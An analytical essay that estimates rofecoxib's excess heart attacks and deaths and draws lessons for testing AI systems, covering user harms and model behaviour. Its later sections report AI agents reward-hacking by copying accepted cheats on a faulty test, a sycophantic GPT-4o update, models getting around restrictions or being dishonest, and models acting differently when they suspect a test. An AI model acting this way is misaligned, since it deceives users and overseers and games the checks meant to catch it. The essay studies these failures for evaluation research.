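The number of prescriptions is the most reliable input. The yearly figures in the Boston study of hospital admissions add up to almost the same total, 106.5 million.

The amount of high-dose use is less certain. The FDA had approved high doses only for short-term use, and if those prescriptions were shorter than the others, the calculation overstates their contribution. Tablet strength is also an imperfect guide to dose, since some Kaiser patients took half a 50 mg tablet and others took two 25 mg tablets. However, Graham testified that the 2002 label change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

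The relative risk of 5 for high doses is the weakest input, because it comes from only 24 heart attacks in VIGOR. High doses made up fewer than a fifth of the prescriptions but account for 46% of the estimated harm. With the lower background rate and 25-day prescriptions, the confidence interval for the relative risk (1.68 to 20.13) gives a range of about 7,000 to 190,000 excess events at high doses alone.

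The calculation also requires rofecoxib's risk compared with no drug, but VIGOR compared it with naproxen. If naproxen prevented 14% of heart attacks, as the observational studies pooled by Jüni and colleagues suggested, the figure of 5 should be 4.3. If it prevented a quarter, the figure should be about 3.8. In the Kaiser study, however, people taking naproxen had slightly more events than past NSAID users (odds ratio 1.14, interval 1.00 to 1.30). Naproxen therefore probably accounts for only a modest part of the problem. The larger concern is that chance may have exaggerated VIGOR's ratio, which was based on very few events. The Kaiser study's estimate for high doses of rofecoxib, compared with past NSAID use, was 3.

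A relative risk of 2 at standard doses is easier to defend. APPROVe found 1.92 for all thrombotic events and about 2.5 for heart attacks. Most studies of medical records suggest a smaller increase. Kaiser's figure was 1.23, and Bally and colleagues found 1.35 for people who had taken up to 25 mg a day for more than a month. If the risk grew with time, a three-year trial would also overstate the danger to typical users, because the roughly 20 million Americans who took rofecoxib used it for only about five months on average.

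The background rates make almost as much difference as the relative risks. The lower rate came from CLASS, a trial that compared celecoxib with older NSAIDs. Because CLASS had no placebo group, its rate may already include heart attacks that NSAIDs caused. The higher rate came from people in TennCare, Tennessee's health programme for people on low incomes. The rate across the whole Kaiser study was much lower:

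8,143 events ÷ 2,302,029 patient-years = 3.5 per 1,000 patient-years

With that rate and 25-day prescriptions, Graham's relative risks give about 40,000 excess events instead of 88,000 or more. But a rate of 3.5 is probably too low for rofecoxib users, because most of the Kaiser members were taking ibuprofen and many were young. Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee about an observational study in which naproxen users had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of those healthy enough for VIGOR. The true rate for rofecoxib users probably lies between Kaiser's and TennCare's.

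Graham's calculation assumes that rofecoxib multiplies the risk by the same factor in sick and healthy people. At high doses, it implies 32 to 50 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, while VIGOR found about six. The extra heart attacks in VIGOR and APPROVe would imply a national total of about 33,000 to 40,000 if real users had been as healthy as the trial participants. Real users were sicker, so the total could well be higher.

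### The estimates of 28,000 and 160,000

Graham had given a much lower figure a few weeks before he testified. In a memorandum of 30 September 2004, the day of the withdrawal, he estimated that rofecoxib had contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003. The FDA posted the memorandum online in November after The Wall Street Journal published parts of it, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. The estimate covered 92.8 million prescriptions, as PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) reported.

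The figure of 28,000, unlike the later one, came from the Kaiser research. *Drug Recalls*, an encyclopedia entry that reprints parts of the memorandum, gives preliminary relative risks of 3.7 at high doses and 1.5 at standard doses, both compared with celecoxib. Applying those risks to Kaiser's overall event rate, and assuming each prescription lasted a month, gives about 24,000 excess events, which is close to Graham's total. Graham told the senators that 28,000 was "extremely conservative". It may well be too low, because it leaves out any harm that celecoxib would also have caused.

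Graham also cited the cardiologist Eric Topol's estimate of up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. Topol started from early APPROVe results, in which 3.5% of people on rofecoxib and 1.9% of those on placebo had a heart attack or stroke. The difference is 16 extra events per 1,000 people, and he applied that rate to ten million users.

This calculation is flawed because people in APPROVe took part for nearly two and a half years on average. If ten million people had taken rofecoxib for that long, their use would add up to about 24 million patient-years, nearly three times the total American use. Applying APPROVe's final result of 7.2 extra thrombotic events per 1,000 patient-years to the 7.3 to 8.9 million patient-years of actual use gives 53,000 to 64,000 extra events. Topol presented 160,000 as a potential total and wrote more cautiously that there might be "tens of thousands" of victims.

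### A check against the pooled trials

*Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration, 2013) drew on a much larger body of trial evidence. It used individual participants' records from most of the relevant trials, including some unpublished ones. The comparison of coxibs with placebo covered 184 trials, with 88,367 participants and 52,466 patient-years.

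The main outcome was a major vascular event, meaning a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke or a death from vascular disease. The rate was 8.2 per 1,000 patient-years on placebo, and coxibs multiplied it by 1.37 (interval 1.14 to 1.66). That means about three extra events per 1,000 people treated for a year, one of them fatal. Rofecoxib alone had almost the same relative risk, 1.38 (1.07 to 1.80).

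At three extra events per 1,000 patient-years, rofecoxib would have caused 22,000 to 27,000 extra events across all American use. Only 9% of the trial participants had a history of diseased arteries. The relative risk seemed similar in people at low and high risk, so the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration calculated that high-risk patients would have seven or eight extra events per 1,000 a year. American users were a mixture of people at low and high risk, but if all of them had been at high risk, the total would have been 51,000 to 71,000.

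The trials in this check could have missed later harm because they lasted less than a year on average and rarely recorded events long after people stopped treatment. The high-risk figure is uncertain because few participants had diseased arteries. The outcome also includes strokes, which coxibs did not clearly increase. The relative risk was higher for major coronary events alone (non-fatal heart attacks and coronary deaths), at 1.76 (1.31 to 2.37).

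The next table applies Graham's calculation to the different relative risks, assuming 25 days per prescription. The columns show three background rates per 1,000 patient-years.

| Source of the relative risks | Standard dose | High dose | Excess events at 3.5 | At 7.9 | At 12.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPROVe and VIGOR, as Graham used them | 2 | 5 | 40,000 | 88,000 | 138,000 |
| APPROVe, with Kaiser's high-dose figure | 2 | 3 | 30,000 | 68,000 | 107,000 |
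| Pooled coxib trials, coronary events | 1.76 | 1.76 | 20,000 | 44,000 | 69,000 |
| Kaiser, against past NSAID use | 1.23 | 3 | 14,000 | 31,000 | 49,000 |
| Bally and colleagues, over a month of use | 1.35 | 1.56 | 10,000 | 22,000 | 35,000 |

A range of 20,000 to 70,000 covers most of these results and both versions of the check. This range is a judgement rather than a confidence interval, and the true number could lie outside it. A total of 88,000 is possible but requires a high relative risk in patients who were already at fairly high risk. Totals well above 100,000 require almost every input to be near the top of its plausible range.

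These figures leave out heart failure. The trialists found that coxibs roughly doubled the risk of hospital admission for it (relative risk 2.28, interval 1.62 to 3.20). The figures also cover only the United States, although about three quarters of the 80 million people who took rofecoxib lived elsewhere. The worldwide total was therefore probably larger, but multiplying the American figure by four would require assuming that people in other countries took the drug for as long and had the same background risk.

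### What Merck and the FDA objected to

Senator Grassley asked Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, for the company's own estimate. Gilmartin declined to give one and told the Senate Finance Committee that the published figures were "just speculation". He argued that heart attacks have many causes, that APPROVe showed no difference in risk until after 18 months, and that the FDA had called the risk to any one person very small.

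The first point is true of each patient, but researchers can still estimate the harm to a population. A very small risk to each patient can also cause a great deal of harm when 20 million people take the drug. Contrary to the second point, the extra risk probably began within the first months of use. If the second point were right, few Americans would have taken rofecoxib long enough to be harmed, because average use was about five months.

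Sandra Kweder of the FDA objected that Graham's figures came from a mathematical model built on a series of assumptions. This is a fair warning about precision, because changing the assumptions changes the estimate a lot. But even cautious assumptions give at least 10,000 excess events, so her objection is no reason to think the number was small.

Kweder also asked the senators to consider the drug's benefits to the stomach. The 2013 trials partly support this argument. Compared with placebo, coxibs raised the risk of serious stomach and upper bowel complications 1.8-fold, while ibuprofen and naproxen raised it about fourfold. But only about 2% of these complications were fatal, so preventing one did not make up for causing a heart attack.

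If rofecoxib had never gone on sale, fewer people would have been spared than the drug harmed, because many patients would have taken another NSAID instead. In the 2013 analysis, diclofenac had about the same vascular risk as the coxibs (rate ratio 1.41 against placebo), so taking it instead would have prevented few heart attacks. High-dose naproxen did not clearly raise the risk (0.93, interval 0.69 to 1.27), so patients who took it instead would have benefited much more.

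### How many died?

Graham told the senators that 30 to 40% of the people in his larger estimate had probably died. The Los Angeles Times' *Early Vioxx Alarms Alleged* put this at 26,000 to 55,600 deaths. Graham compared the number of people affected to two to four jetliners crashing every week for five years, though his written testimony asked readers to ignore the difference in fatality rates. In the 2005 paper, he and his colleagues cited a national fatality rate of 44%, which would imply 39,000 to 62,000 deaths.

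These fatality rates look somewhat high. In the Kaiser study, 27% of the serious coronary events were fatal, counting sudden deaths outside hospital. Psaty told the senators that about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. In the pooled trials, about a third of the extra vascular events were deaths.

Kweder went further and said that "these are not real deaths", pointing out that death rates in VIGOR were equal. Deaths were also equal in APPROVe, with ten in each group. But neither trial was large enough to settle whether rofecoxib increased deaths. Together they had 28 more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on the comparison treatments. If 30 to 40% of those had been fatal, as Graham assumed, there should have been about eight to 11 extra deaths. The trials recorded 13 deaths from thrombotic events on rofecoxib and 11 in the comparison groups, a difference of two. By a rough calculation, the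 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from eight fewer deaths to 12 more, which just includes the eight to 11 expected under Graham's assumption.

Larger datasets do show extra deaths. In Merck's Alzheimer's trials, the death rate on rofecoxib was about twice that on placebo, although many of the deaths had no clear link to clots. In the pooled trials, coxibs raised the risk of vascular death by 58% (99% confidence interval 0 to 149%) and of death from any cause by 22% (95% confidence interval 4 to 44%).

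One extra death per 1,000 patient-years, the average in those trials, would mean 7,000 to 9,000 American deaths. Two per 1,000, the figure for high-risk patients, would mean 15,000 to 18,000. Because both the number of events and the fatality rate are uncertain, a reasonable range is about 5,000 to 20,000 deaths.

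## What harms to users could short trials of AI systems miss?

Short trials of AI systems are most likely to miss increases in problems that many people already have, such as loneliness, emotional dependence, mental health crises, lost skills and shifts in political opinion. A case caused by the AI system looks like any other, as heart attacks caused by rofecoxib did. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that loneliness affects about a third of people in industrialised countries. If a chatbot with 500 million users made one more user in a hundred lonely, it would add five million lonely people, whom nobody could distinguish from users who were lonely for other reasons.

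Researchers have begun to look for such harms. Trials lasting a few weeks have found small effects on loneliness and attachment to chatbots. Evidence on whether users lose skills is conflicting, and covert political persuasion has proved much weaker than many people feared.

### Crisis counts without a comparison group

In October 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, estimated how many of its users show signs of a mental health crisis. The shares below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

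| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These counts are alarming, but they cannot show whether ChatGPT causes crises. People become suicidal or psychotic without chatbots, and some of them will write about it to whatever chatbot they use. To estimate the excess, researchers need the rate among similar people who do not use ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not give one. The 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning are compatible with very different effects:

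- If ChatGPT doubled the risk, 600,000 of them would not have been in this state without it.
- If it raised the risk by 20%, the excess would be 200,000.
- If it prevented a fifth of cases, there would have been 1.5 million without it.

The counts also depend on how well OpenAI detects these conversations. The company acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. When a condition is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the count. A system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from false alarms alone, which is most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania.

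OpenAI published the figures alongside an update that it said had made ChatGPT's responses safer. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the new model's responses met the company's standards, up from 27%. The test measured what the model wrote, but not how it affected the people who read it. The endoscopy trials of rofecoxib had a similar limitation, because they counted ulcers rather than serious bleeding.

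### Loneliness and attachment

Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person was assigned to one of nine groups, which combined text or one of two voice styles with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Because all nine groups used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot caused either change. They suggested holidays or the season as other possible causes. VIGOR had the same weakness because it had no placebo group.

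Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how long to talk, and people who are becoming lonelier may turn to a chatbot more. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to chatbots for hours.

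Other researchers have compared people who use a chatbot with people who do not. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes a three-week trial in which some participants talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, and the others played word games.

<br>

Earlier trials that followed chatbot users over time lasted only three to five weeks, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). *Tailored to you* (2026), which describes its results as longitudinal, followed 992 people for five days.

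Another approach is to take AI away from people who already use it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most of them used AI mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a difference that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help instead of AI. Two weeks after the trial, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

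This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that even practical use of AI can make people slightly lonelier. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group could earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. By the end, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out. The researchers planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so a trial of this size could easily miss an effect a third as large.

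In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether repeated use has effects that a single conversation does not. They altered the internal activity of an AI model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

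In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points. Yet after four weeks, people who had used a friendly version were more interested in future AI companionship than people who had used a cold one, an effect that was not detectable after a single conversation. A one-day test would therefore have overestimated the friendly versions' lasting appeal and missed users' growing attachment.

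Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of the four-week participants as showing signs of dependence, because these participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that using a friendly version instead of a cold one led to one additional case for every 23 people. They identified these cases from patterns in survey answers, not from diagnoses. Four weeks with a friendly version had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

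Studies that last much longer tend to lack a randomised comparison. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and did so again about a year later. Using chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot's company.

### Lost skills

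People who rely on AI may lose skills without noticing, because the loss shows only when they work without AI. Even a long test will miss this harm if it measures only how well people perform with AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved performance at first, but when people then worked without it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had not had the help. The trials measured the immediate effects of brief use, so they do not show whether the loss lasts.

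*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their scores in closed-book exams fell. A school that looked only at homework would have concluded that AI was helping. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The harm may also depend on how the AI works. In another trial, a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the loss that unrestricted AI caused.

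The best-known study of lost skill in medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, the growths that APPROVe tried to prevent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

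A longer Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

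| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

A change in the mix of patients, rather than lost skill, may explain much of the Polish result. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before its introduction. That would be surprising if the patients were similar, because AI usually raises detection.

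In Norway, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after the AI was removed, compared with before it was introduced, was 0.93 for experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for inexperienced ones (0.79 to 1.34). The equivalent Polish estimate, 0.69, is below both intervals. A smaller loss is still possible, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The Polish study gave good reason to investigate, but the better-designed Norwegian trial makes a large loss of skill less likely.

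Budzyń and colleagues also raised a problem for trials in which the same doctors work both with and without AI. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, their work without AI will be worse than ordinary care, and the trial will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

### Covert persuasion

Many people fear that a company could gradually change its users' political views by giving a chatbot hidden instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. Participants used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups for eight more:

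- In the covert group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- In the control group, the chatbot behaved normally.
- In the open group, the chatbot also behaved normally, but each person had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

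One reason is that the covert messages seldom reached people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The messages also had little effect on the people who received them, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

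A short experiment can therefore overstate a harm as well as miss one. In the open conversation, everyone received a full dose of persuasion, which rarely happens in ordinary use. The researchers also measured the effect immediately afterwards, and some of the 21 points would probably have faded later.

The result does not rule out all covert persuasion, because Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot's arguments subtle and did not train the model specifically to persuade. They chose basic income because they expected views on it to be easy to change. The effect on a more divisive issue might be even smaller, but even a 1-point shift could decide a close election.

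### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

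Automated tests of the update's behaviour had generally looked good. So had an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' positive reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

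The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A longer A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that people who used a flattering AI for three weeks became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Yet when offered a choice of AI styles, most participants preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood.

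OpenAI caught the problem quickly because anyone could see the flattery in the model's answers. An increase in loneliness or suicidal thoughts would have been much harder to see. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of harm to users, and a few days of use would have given little chance to measure any.

### What better tests would cost

A company could withhold a new feature from a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with everyone else. Large AI companies have enough users to detect even small increases in rare problems. The table applies the formula used earlier for APPROVe to OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning, with 80% power:

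| Increase in the weekly rate | Users needed in each group for one week |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52,000 |
| 20% | 290,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 million |
| 5% | 4.3 million |

Even 4.3 million people is only about 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. But false alarms would make the test less sensitive. If half the flagged users were false alarms, a true 20% increase would look like 10%, and the test would need nearly four times as many people to detect it. A friendlier model might also encourage more people to confide in it, which would raise the number of flagged users even if crises didn't increase.

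A more basic limitation is that OpenAI can find these signs only in conversations with ChatGPT, so it can compare two versions of the chatbot, but it can't compare using ChatGPT with using no chatbot. That comparison requires surveys or medical records, which need people's consent and cost more to collect.

Trials that use surveys to measure common problems need far fewer people. To detect a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations with 80% power, a trial needs about 1,600 people per group, before allowing for dropouts. Paying one group to avoid AI for a year at Zhao and colleagues' rate of $40 a week would cost about $3.3 million. A large company could afford that, but getting people to comply would be harder. Only 81% of those who finished the two-week abstention had fully complied, and people who need AI for work might refuse to join at all. Zhao and colleagues also warn that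 people who have never used AI are becoming too scarce to run trials on the effects of starting to use it.

Staged release, in which a few users get an update before everyone else, costs less. It exposes fewer people to a fault, but it can reveal only harms that appear during the early stages and that someone is measuring. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if users liked it. However, volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and delaying an update can also cause harm. Holding back the October 2025 update for several months would have left people in crisis with a model that gave worse responses.

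Long trials are also difficult because companies replace their models quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. At that pace, a trial as long as APPROVe would span about 15 versions, and its results would come long after the first version had been replaced.

Researchers can partly avoid this by testing a feature that lasts from one version to the next, such as friendliness or memory of past conversations. A company could keep a small random group without that feature for a year, update the underlying model for everyone, and survey both groups regularly. The result would be an average across several models, so researchers might not be able to tell which version caused a harm. People without the feature would also miss any benefits it had, and some might switch to a competitor that offered it.

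## What can short tests show about how an AI system itself will behave?

A short test can prove within hours that an AI system misbehaves in a particular situation. A clean result proves much less. A system might pass a short test and still misbehave later for any of three reasons:

- The failure may be rare. The trials that compared rofecoxib with placebo before its approval had this problem, because they covered too few patient-years to reliably detect even a doubling of risk.
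- The failure may appear only after long operation or a particular history. This resembles the delayed risk that Merck claimed for rofecoxib, which a short trial would miss however many people took part.
- The system may behave differently when it suspects a test. This has no counterpart in a drug. Rofecoxib blocked COX-2 in the same way whether or not the person taking it was in a trial.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

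Suppose testers give a system the same kind of task n times and it never fails. If the runs are independent and the true chance of failure in each is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million runs.

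| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 1.5 million | 0.0002% | 2 |

The last two rows correspond to rates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported from monitoring a model in use. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of the company's safety reports, its monitors found Claude Mythos Preview getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Few developers could run enough realistic tests before release to establish rates that low. But monitoring counts only the failures it detects. One long task can also involve hundreds of outputs, so the rate per task may be much higher.

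The rule of three works only when the event would never happen without the thing being tested. Heart attacks happen without rofecoxib, so researchers had to compare two groups, and APPROVe needed 72 events to show a difference. There is no such background rate for an AI system breaking into a stranger's computer, so one confirmed case proves that the system can do it.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

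Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each run came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts would look safe in an ordinary test, but here it counts as a warning.

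The forecast depends on how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. This table uses invented figures in which the factor is two thirds:

| Number of queries | Logarithm (base 10) of the highest probability | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
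|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended it.

Researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across all settings was about fiftyfold. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

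Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They gave it multiple-choice questions under many different sets of background instructions. In the most important cases, no instructions in the test sample made the model favour the bad option. The method still forecast how often such instructions would turn up in a larger sample, with an average error of about a factor of ten, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

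This method improves on counting failures. The rofecoxib trials had no equivalent, since nobody could measure how close a healthy patient had come to a heart attack. But the method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people may use a model in new settings or adapt their requests to it. They also checked their forecasts on at most a few hundred thousand queries, while popular models answer billions a day.

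### Failures that depend on what came before

An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, may behave well alone but cheat after seeing what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty. Honest agents could submit correct code and fail that test, or report that the test was broken. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and agents that did so counted as cheating.

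Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. When agents could see a shared record in which a teammate's cheat appeared as accepted, 94% did. When the record held only honest work, 4% did. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
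| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its true rate of cheating in that situation could still be as high as about 3.5%.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it. A warning from an honest agent discouraged copying more than rejection did, especially if no cheat had been accepted yet.

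The effect also carried over to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem 70% of the time, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect seems to depend on the agent's own memory of the conversation.

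Vaid concluded that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of failure, and recommended letting them see other agents' graded work during tests. That seems right, though the experiments involved only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. Of 68 lone agents told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams with an empty record who were not told this, four cheated. A tester who left out that instruction would have got a much more reassuring result.

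If rofecoxib had become dangerous only after 18 months, researchers would have had to wait 18 months to find out. Vaid, by contrast, could give an agent the relevant history in seconds by adding a teammate's cheat to its record. A short test can therefore reveal this sort of failure if the tester thinks to include the right history.

Some failures may still require long runs to measure fully. In 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after a planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. A one-round test would have caught the cheating but missed the increase. However, none of the agents cheated when those networks moved to a second problem, so cheating did not simply increase with time.

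### When the system suspects a test

Many AI models reason in writing before they act, and this reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) does not report full results from scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model had often stated that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in reality.

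Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion that it is being tested, and this method may be getting less reliable. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

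A model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic has therefore tried to measure how often suspicion affects what a model does. It used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scored whether suspicion had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected the results:

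| Model | Share of test transcripts in which suspicion seemed to shape a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objected that Anthropic had said little or nothing about whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, because the answer determines how far to trust the tests. If suspicion only made a model a little more polite, the 43% would hardly matter. If it stopped the model from doing something dangerous, the test results would be badly misleading.

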